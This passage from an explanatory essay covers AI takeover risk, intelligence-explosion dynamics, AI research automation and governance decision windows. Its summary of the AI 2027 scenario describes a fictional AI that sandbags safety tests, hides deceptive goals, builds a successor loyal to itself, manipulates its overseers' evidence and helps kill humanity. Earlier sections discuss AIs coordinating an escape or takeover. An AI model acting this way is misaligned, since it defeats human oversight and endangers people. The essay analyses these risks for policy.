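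Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, adds that having only one try need not be alarming. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the water could be poisoned, but that is very unlikely. The first moon landing was hard, but it worked because engineers had practised under conditions similar enough to the real ones. AI would be different if no safe practice were similar enough to the real conditions, which is a further claim.

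Carlsmith then says that a try is critical when an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it would succeed in killing or disempowering all humans if it tried. From then on, safety depends on the AI's goals. He distinguishes several ways in which AIs could get this advantage, which lead to very different calculations.

If any one of ten AI agents could take over by itself, humans are safe only if all ten behave. If each has an independent 90% chance of behaving, the chance that all ten do is 35%. If a takeover would instead succeed only if all ten worked together, the chance of all ten joining would be one in ten billion, given the same independent 10% risk from each. But if one company trained all ten in the same way, they could share the same flaw, and the risk might be close to 10%.

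AIs may not need to communicate to seize power at the same time. A war could give many of them a reason to try at once, or one AI's rebellion could prompt others to join. Carlsmith therefore thinks it matters how close together the attempts would have to be. Humans might survive two escapes six months apart, because they would have time to regain control in between, but not two that were a few days apart.

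He concludes that people should try to keep any single AI from being able to take over, by spreading power widely and strengthening defences. He is less hopeful about preventing groups of AIs from gaining the advantage, because people would probably need some powerful AIs to restrain the others. Yudkowsky objects that humanity gets only one try at this plan too. That seems right if the AIs could all turn on people together, but a plan that fails only after ten separate betrayals is still much safer than one that fails after a single betrayal.

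The boundary may also be unclear. Carlsmith notes that a series of AIs might each have a slightly better chance of a successful takeover than the one before, so there might be no identifiable first try. And if people survive the first try, they may build something more powerful and have to get that right too, as in the last row of the table.

Yudkowsky still thinks decisions can matter. In his account, good engineers succeed partly because they recognise projects that are beyond them and don't start. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that building a superintelligence by current methods gives a 5% chance of a good outcome and refusing to build it gives 70%. Anyone who could make that decision for the whole world could change the chance of a good outcome by 65 percentage points. The low odds apply to building it, and refusing is also a decision. The example doesn't settle whether anyone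 is in a position to refuse for everybody.

### Fewer decisions, more influence

Some philosophers conclude instead that few remaining decisions mean great influence. Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", meaning that the next few centuries are the most dangerous and decisive that humanity will face. One version of the idea is that if people are about to invent a technology, such as superintelligence, that lets whoever controls it lock in their values permanently, almost everything important will be settled within a few decades. MacAskill writes that this period is "essentially a single point in time" compared with the billions of years that could follow. The people alive then would have far more influence than anyone later.

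MacAskill set out this view to argue against it. He measures a time's influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then, rather than investing them for later. He doubts that people today are among the most influential who will ever live.

MacAskill's main argument starts from how unlikely we are to be among the most influential people ever, before considering any evidence about our place in history. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion to come, it is one in a hundred million. To raise even that chance to 10%, we would need evidence about ten million times more likely if we are that influential than if we aren't, and statisticians already call a ratio of one hundred decisive. The arguments about superintelligence are informal,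 and MacAskill doesn't think they come close to that strength.

He also suspects that people overrate the importance of whatever is in front of them. More than two thousand years ago, Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin, urged him to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin unified China, but the dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

MacAskill also argues that influence has grown over time. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had hardly any idea how to improve the distant future. Someone then who wanted to improve it would have done better to leave their money to us. If knowledge and moral understanding keep improving, our descendants will know better than we do how to use their opportunities.

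Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's first argument assumes humanity has a vast future, whereas Parfit and others called the present decisive precisely because humanity might not survive it. If there is a 10% chance that the current generation is the last, we have to average over short futures as well as long ones, and in a short future it isn't surprising to be among the most influential people left. On Mogensen's figures, the starting probability rises from one in a million trillion to at least about 1 in 77,000, which is still low but more than ten trillion times higher.

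Mogensen also finds it odd to say that influence grows, since earlier people shape the world in which later people act. MacAskill can say this only because he doesn't count what people achieve by investing as influence, and Mogensen argues that he never draws a clear line between investing and spending. For example, MacAskill counts time spent creating more altruists as an investment but seems to treat lasting changes in a society's values as a direct effect.

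MacAskill has since moved away from his earlier scepticism. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said that people who reasoned from the details of a technology had made better predictions about the coronavirus, solar power and AI than people who relied on long-run historical trends. He now sees the next five to ten years as special partly because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He acknowledged that most superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, don't share his view.

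The question of steering doesn't depend on who wins this debate. Congress could have 40 points of steering power without its members being among the million most influential people who will ever live. Being at a hinge doesn't guarantee influence either, because the last decision has no steering power if both options lead to the same result. MacAskill notes that a farmer in the Central African Republic may have no access to the opportunities that make the present influential. That farmer's influence doesn't depend on how few decisions other people have left.

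A runaway might leave many decisions rather than few. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* presents a 2025 paper by MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, who expect AI that speeds up research to bring consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions "in rapid succession". If a government faced a hundred such decisions in one year and had time to think properly about only ten, it would rush or neglect the other ninety. It might in principle have enormous power to steer the outcome, but it could use only as much of that power as it had time for.

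## How much time a runaway would leave for deciding

How many of those hundred decisions a government could think through depends on how fast AI improves and how fast the government works. Fatalists assume that AI would improve far faster than governments could act. Economists' models of research provide a rough check on AI's speed, and the dates of past laws and treaties show how long governments take.

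### The feedback loop

Suppose a company's AI systems can do everything its research staff do. The company runs many copies of them to look for better ways to build AI. One copy finds a way to do the same work with half the computing power. The company can now run twice as many copies on the same machines, and these look for the next improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intelligence explosion" for a loop like this that compresses years of progress into months or less. Hinton co-wrote the paper, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

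They concentrate on software because a company can use an improved AI system almost immediately, while making better chips requires factories that take years to build. They also estimate how large the automated workforce would be at the start. OpenAI's computers can produce about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. At that rate, the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, or between two million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. By comparison, the leading companies each employ a few thousand researchers.

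The estimate assumes that expert AI researchers would cost no more to run than today's models. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast more modest growth, to hundreds of thousands of effective workers per company within a year or two. Even 20 million workers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because many would duplicate each other's work or wait for computing power to run their experiments.

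### A simple model of the speed

The loop speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. A simple model captures this with one number, r:

software level = (total research effort so far)^r

The software level measures how much research a fixed set of computers can do. Once AI does all the research, the effort added each month is proportional to the software level.

Doubling the software level requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is 1.5, that factor is 1.59, so each doubling takes 1.59 times as much work as the one before. But twice as many researchers are now doing the work, so it takes only 1.59/2, or 79%, of the time. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work, and twice the workforce needs 35% longer. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table uses an assumed four months for the first doubling.

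| Doubling | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.0 months | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 2nd | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 3rd | 2.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| 5th | 1.6 | 4.0 | 13.1 |
| All five | about 13 | 20 | about 39 |

After five doublings, the same computers do 32 times as much research. Those doublings take a little over a year in the fast case and more than three years in the slow one.

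Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general version. With values averaged from past AI research, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take five weeks. The 17 months would start only once AI does all the research, which has not happened yet.

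A higher software level also doesn't translate directly into danger. Thirty-two times as many copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would have. But the copies could work on making their successors cleverer, a possibility the model leaves out.

### What r might be

The main estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. It compares growth in published papers with growth in software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Its central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, so each suggests a loop that speeds up.

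The three estimates are very uncertain. Only the one for language models has a 90% range entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21. The widest range runs from 0.38 to 2.71. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take three times as long as the last, and at the top about two-thirds as long.

Counting papers also misses ideas borrowed from other fields. The design behind today's language models uses a technique inspired by work on computer vision. Correcting for this would probably raise r. But computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger machines, and correcting for that would lower r. Ho and Whitfill also point out that economists developed the model for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few percent a year. Nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

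Their other method uses OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers since late 2022. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for the rest, OpenAI's inputs grew slightly faster than software efficiency did, and r comes out at about 0.96. So two reasonable methods disagree about whether progress would speed up or slow down.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several philosophical critics who think the case for an intelligence explosion rests on poorly supported assumptions about accelerating growth.

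### Whether computing sets a limit

A larger workforce can think of more experiments, but it needs computers to run them. Ho and Whitfill show that if computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort and its supply stays fixed, the effective value of r falls to a third of the estimate. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 then becomes 0.4 to about 0.6, and the loop dies out.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines another standard formula, in which extra thinking helps less and less without extra computing. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. Epoch AI, which Forethought quotes, knew of no good estimate of how strongly research depends on having both thinking and computing. Even with a limit of 30, a year's progress would take about twelve days, so computing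 would have to be a much tighter constraint to give lawmakers time to decide.

Later work has not settled the dispute. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some results at large scale from very small tests, and better predictions would reduce the need for large experiments. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to say how often a small test is enough.

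If r is below 1, the software loop cannot keep accelerating by itself, but AI progress wouldn't stop. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, so it more than triples each year.

Given these uncertainties, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The paper describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers.

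### The time each generation takes

If r stayed at 1.5 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. That can't happen, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives one reason. In the usual equations, every improvement is useful the instant it exists, but an AI system has to build its successor before the successor can help. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". If it can't fall below some minimum, progress can't become infinite by any given date, however much better each generation is.

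Progress could still be extremely fast. Suppose that each generation takes three months, about as long as some of today's large training runs, and that each system's capability equals the previous system's capability plus its square. Starting from 1, capability would rise to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within a year. The company would have four chances to stop and examine a system before building the next, but the last system would be 43 times as capable as the one the staff had just examined.

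So a minimum generation time guarantees some branching points, but people may not learn enough to use them. Ord warns that bigger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Companies could also shorten the loop by improving a model after its main training or the software around it. Governments could lengthen it, and Ord mentions enforced pauses and monthly limits on capability growth.

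### How much of the research AI already does

The most detailed public evidence is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the newest model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

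Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic's experiments are more informative. In one, models had to make a small AI training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends on how slow the original program was, but the improvement between models is real.

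In another experiment, AI agents worked on the open safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

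Choosing what to try next seems harder for models. Anthropic found 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another model, which was shown how the session ended, rated the AI's suggestion above the human's 64% of the time. On 127 moments where the human had chosen well, it did so only about 20% of the time. A system that replaced researchers would have to match their good decisions as well as avoid their bad ones.

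Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They also cite *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by two METR researchers and seven other economists (METR, 2026). It found that productivity gains had not reached the level at which AI progress would sustain its own acceleration, though Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close.

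In August, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reviewed much of the same evidence. They concluded that software skills were improving exponentially but found the evidence on research judgement less clear. They also found it unclear how much automation had sped up AI progress so far. Writing eight times as much code doesn't necessarily make a company's models improve eight times as fast.

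Anthropic attributes the difference to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI makes 80% of the work eight times faster and the other 20% stays the same, the whole goes only 3.3 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time, the whole would be only five times faster. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

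A company can remove this bottleneck by having people review less. One professor predicted that companies would try to remove the humans "by all means" once people became the bottleneck. The model treats such delays as part of how research works, but companies choose some of them and can decide every month whether to keep human review.

### Reasons to doubt the figures

*Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic published its report while preparing to sell shares to the public. The company therefore benefits if investors believe its product will soon improve itself. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw "some marketing" in the report along with many sincere beliefs. Anthropic's report also says that an option to pause AI development would be good for the world, which is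 an unusual way to attract investors. Its figures are most trustworthy where Anthropic lists reasons to discount them, and least trustworthy where a Claude model judged the work of other Claude models.

The professor's prediction comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But sixteen doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, and eleven mentioned computing power as a limit.

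People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some company researchers said they had watched one sceptical prediction after another fail. Sceptics replied that believers choose to work at these companies, and that the companies need to impress investors. The interviews can't show who is right. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they didn't choose at random, and held the interviews roughly six to nine months before most of Anthropic's strongest results.

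Better measurements would help. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed fourteen, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert the research and how many mistakes get past human reviewers. They proposed them because benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, measure what a model can do in a test, not how much it speeds up a real company. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published some similar figures, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither has proposed a value at which it would limit automation. Without one, a figure can rise from 1% to 26% without reaching a level at which the company has agreed to make a decision.

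### When the loop might start

Many of the forecasts with short timelines point to 2028. The AI Futures Project forecasts an automated coder that year, and Kokotajlo forecasts the automation of the whole research process. Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of that year at 60%, according to *Welcome to May 5, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's target for a "true automated researcher" is March 2028, though a company's target is a poor forecast. Fist and Khan cite a simple METR model which projects that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

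Much depends on how quickly models progress to longer tasks, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, could complete tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time. Reaching 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, at the same success rate takes 5.4 doublings. Chan and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about three months, Anthropic at four, and Fist and Khan at seven. All three regard the growth as exponential, but their doubling times give dates of about mid-2027, the end of 2027 and spring 2029.

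Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it does so this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. This milestone is broader than automating AI research, which is digital and has clear measures of success, so AI could automate that research decades before it masters every other desk job. But if the loop started in 2028 and ran as fast as in the r = 1.5 column, AI would probably master the remaining jobs in less than twenty years, so people who accept both sets of dates have to expect a slow loop.

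### How long institutions take to decide

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues that AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act. He worries that the first serious measures are at least a year behind. Amodei runs a company that the rules would cover and is promoting his own bill, but the record of past decisions mostly supports his view that political institutions act slowly.

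Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis, 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The European Union's AI Act came into force 39 months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its duties took effect in stages after that. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on medium-range nuclear missiles in November 1981 and signed a treaty six years later. Legislators can act much faster in an emergency. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4.

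The number of decisions that an institution can take one after another is roughly

number of decisions = window / time per decision

The window in the table is the time that five doublings take. This is only an example, because nobody has shown that a 32-fold gain is a point of no return.

| Decision | Time taken | In 13 months (r = 1.5) | In 39 months (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency law (Patriot Act) | 1.5 months | 9 | 26 |
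| Company release (GPT-4) | 6 months | 2 | 6 or 7 |
| Major US law (Dodd-Frank) | 22 months | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| EU AI Act | 39 months | 0.3 | 1 |
| Arms-control treaty (1987) | 72 months | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A number below 1 means the institution can't finish in time unless it starts before the loop does. In the fast case, that rules out everything here except emergency laws and company decisions. The nine emergency laws are also optimistic examples, because the Patriot Act followed an attack that everyone had seen.

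A runaway might begin without the public seeing it. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep for themselves any models that can do AI research. Fist and Khan write that companies already use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. More would also change during any delay as progress sped up. OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face breach about six days late, and at ten times today's pace, six days would bring as much progress as two months do now.

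Lawmakers have much more time if they act before the loop starts. If AI takes over AI research at the end of 2028 and five doublings follow in 13 months, the window that opened in December 2026 lasts about 37 months. A law that took as long as Dodd-Frank would be finished 15 months before the window closed. A treaty that took as long as the missile treaty would still come too late, and Anthropic notes that the inspections and trust behind such treaties took decades to build. Lawmakers who wait for proof that the loop has started lose almost two-thirds of the window.

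Starting early also has drawbacks. Amodei admits that laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed pointless requirements while missing the real dangers, and that governments often have good reasons to be slow. One interviewee told Field and colleagues that limits could handicap useful work if set too early and are useless if set too late.

One option is to pass a law, however slowly, that lets officials make later decisions quickly. Amodei wants a system like the one the US uses to approve aircraft, with independent testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Congress would have to decide once, and officials could then act on each new model. Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare measures in advance, such as a procedure for pausing particular research in a data centre, and activate them as evidence comes in.

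Officials can already move quickly when they have the power. Late on a Friday afternoon in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited undefined national security concerns. The power to stop a dangerous model quickly could also be used against a harmless one, which is why Amodei's proposal limits that power to four kinds of risk and adds protection against political favouritism.

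## The decisions that scenarios and proposals place ahead

Officials can act quickly on a decision they have prepared for, so it helps to know which decisions are coming. Kokotajlo's group has published two long scenarios that include some of them, one describing what its writers thought was likely to happen and the other what they think should happen. More recently, some have been named by people who would have to make these decisions, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, members of Congress and the UN secretary-general.

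### A committee of ten

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent. It is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and makes a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week.

OpenBrain's safety researchers have some evidence against Agent-4. When they add random noise to the model, it gets better at certain safety tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes that detect what a model is thinking about also pick up many thoughts of deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and each oddity could be harmless. The researchers write a memo, which someone leaks to the New York Times in October. After a public outcry, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of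 government officials and company leaders.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, and that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against them. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests extra safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

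The story then splits into two endings. In both, Agent-4 is misaligned and the committee members know the same things. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the other, two members change sides, so the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and humanity survives.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. The company deploys Agent-5 in November and soon gives it more independence. That month China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President turns them down because America is winning. December is probably the last month in which people could have taken back control, and in mid-2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. The people in charge therefore get at least three more chances after the vote, but these fail for the same reason, which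 is that Agent-5 is by then arranging the evidence the committee sees.

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, which forces them to write to each other in English. It brings in dozens of outside experts, who question isolated copies. The copies contradict each other, which is enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The company then builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up. OpenBrain regains its lead because the President merges its five main American rivals into it, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

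The slowdown is short, and OpenBrain has a superintelligence by April 2028. Both endings have one by the middle of that year, so the vote mostly determines whose goals the superintelligence has. Even in the better ending, the safety team asks for more time in April and doesn't get it. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials then has control.

The committee has so few options in October because of what other people chose earlier in the story:

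- In February 2027 the President decides not to nationalise OpenBrain and only tightens the security terms of a contract. The new terms come too late to stop China from stealing one of the company's models, which helps DeepCent stay close behind.
- In March OpenBrain gives its models a faster way of thinking, "neuralese", that people can't read. In October nobody can look up what Agent-4 is planning.
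- In May, as new security clearances come in, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might talk to outsiders.
- In August Chinese diplomats raise the idea of an arms-control treaty and get nowhere, so in October America can slow down only by slowing down alone.
- By September OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 for its computer security, which makes the model hard to switch off.

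Readable reasoning might have given the committee proof instead of suspicion, and a slowdown under a treaty would have had much smaller downsides. The choice made in March may matter as much as the vote, because the better ending depends on reversing that choice. Yet it is an ordinary engineering decision, and nobody in the story treats it as one about the future of humanity.

The scenario's creators don't recommend the slowdown ending. They first wrote the ending they found most plausible, in which the AIs win, and then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. In an appendix, they say they prefer slowing down to racing but disagree with many of the choices in both endings.

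They also find it very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4. In that case there would be no memo and no vote, and the last real decision would be an earlier one. The branch also depends on OpenBrain being far ahead of other American companies. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* dropped that assumption and gave OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. In that scenario, a committee that oversees only OpenBrain can't slow the other two companies.

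### Nine steps to 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents Plan A, the group's recommendation. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

The main choice falls to the American president who wins the 2028 election. Kokotajlo described five options in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under Plan D, for "default", the companies race on. Plan C adds safety rules, but only as many as America can afford without losing its lead, so they delay progress by a few months at most. Plan B does the same while sabotaging Chinese AI. Plan S stops the creation of new AIs altogether. Plan A is a deal with China to go slowly. It requires roughly these decisions, in this order:

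1. The president offers China a deal instead of racing.
2. China accepts, and both countries declare where their AI chips are.
3. Everyone stops training new models while the two governments negotiate.
4. Training resumes on condition that companies publish how they train their most powerful models.
5. Both countries build their new data centres where the other can put them out of action if the deal collapses.
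6. From the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, at the same time and by the same amount.
7. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as good as the best human experts, and use them mainly to work out how to make stronger ones safe.
8. Around 2040 they judge that the AIs are trustworthy and give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons.
9. The AIs begin the rapid self-improvement that leads to superintelligence.

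The first step is the least certain, and the story assumes it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the earlier scenario, explains that in the story America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial guide that quotes the plan's creators at length, says they expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies. They don't work out how a president would overcome it.

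The new president may also have less time to choose than in the story, where companies still haven't automated programming in 2028 and the president takes office in January 2029. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that things will probably go a bit faster than that. He forecasts about an even chance that AI will have taken over AI research before the inauguration.

The time to get China's agreement is also limited. Alexander thinks China might accept a treaty because it is losing and would prefer an enforced tie. That reason disappears if China catches up, and the plan's creators agree that a treaty would then be harder to get. If an American president waits for a crisis before acting, the US may already have lost its lead.

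Some decisions have to be made before the plan's first step. Inspectors would need devices that show what a data centre is doing without exposing everything in it, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that getting them ready would take one to two years. For a deal in 2029, somebody has to start paying for the work in 2027 or early 2028. The initial hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, so one philanthropist or a minor budget line could keep the option open. Funding this work is one of the cheapest decisions in the plan, and it doesn't require an agreement with China first.

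The fourth step leaves a lot of bargaining for later. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal, because it details how the two governments would see each other's computing but gives no procedure for deciding what to allow. The plan's creators describe a looser arrangement, in which the countries watch each other's research, discuss anything they dislike and perhaps agree to ban it. Kokotajlo compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff were constantly in touch about supplies and invasions without trusting each other. If he is right, the deal would consist of thousands of small agreements, and counting it as one decision leaves out nearly all of the work.

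The fifth step exists because a failed deal could leave the world worse off than no deal. Countries would keep adding chips during the deal, so if it collapsed they might resume racing with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. In the story, each side builds its new data centres within easy reach of the other, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's creators, argues that the collapse of the deal is a bigger and more neglected danger than secret projects. The same worry led the group to prefer Plan A to Plan S, a complete halt. They note that the START treaties on nuclear weapons collapsed after thirty years, and think a halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade. People who expect a halt to last, or who doubt that stronger AIs will help with safety research, have good reason to prefer Plan S.

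The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which leaves a 4–17% chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe. These figures are guesses, and Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely politicians are to adopt the plan by the time he discussed it with Lawfare. Still, the people who know the plan best don't think the decisions in it are likely to go the right way.

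Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about the order of steps. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain would lose its lead within about two months if it slowed down alone. If China instead slows down when America does, Congress or a president can gain a lot of time without anyone else's consent.

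The plan leaves out at least one option, a government takeover of the AI companies. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why this never happens, arguing that a takeover would be popular, that the Defense Production Act of 1950 provides the authority, and that a country that once banned alcohol is capable of drastic measures. The group's earlier scenario does include something close to a takeover, so leaving it out of the later one was a narrative choice.

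### What company leaders propose

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told The Guardian in December 2025 that humanity would have to decide whether to let AI systems train their own successors, and that he expected the decision between 2027 and 2030. He considered it the biggest decision ahead because it could lead to enormous benefits or to people losing control.

A company could hand its research and development over to AI through a series of staffing and budget choices, without its leaders ever meeting to decide whether AI should train its successors. By August 2026, AI was already doing about a quarter of this work at Anthropic with little supervision.

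Amodei's latest proposal would set a definite time for making a decision. He opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training.

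How much a wait achieves depends on how fast the models are improving. In the earlier example based on Ord's work, each generation took three months and capability rose from 1 to 1,806 in a year. With a wait of either 60 or 90 days after each generation, the company could finish only two generations in that year, and capability would reach 6. Real progress won't follow that formula, but a fixed delay has the most effect when each generation is much better than the last.

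Kokotajlo gave several reasons in July for thinking that three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, though he wasn't discussing Amodei's proposal. A clever misaligned model may hide its goals, so tests won't reveal every failure. The route to superintelligence probably includes several new kinds of AI, and researchers may have to start over more than once. Safety measures can themselves take time. He expects the work to take more than a year, and isn't sure that a decade would be enough if only humans did it.

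The two positions are closer than they look, because Amodei's wait would apply to every much stronger model. Six such models would mean up to 18 months of waiting. But a company could avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counts as "much stronger". And after 90 days, somebody would still have to look at the evidence and stop a dangerous model, as the committee in *AI 2027* had to.

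On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

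This closely resembles the moving ceiling in *AI 2040*, except that companies, not governments, would set it. Measuring ability is the hard part. Pachocki suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to work together, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of text. If the companies choose a poor measure, they could build something dangerous without breaking any of their promises.

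Neither proposal was in force in early December. Amodei's proposal needs a law, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves. OpenAI's needs only the companies' agreement, so they could adopt or abandon it much more quickly.

### Congress and the United Nations

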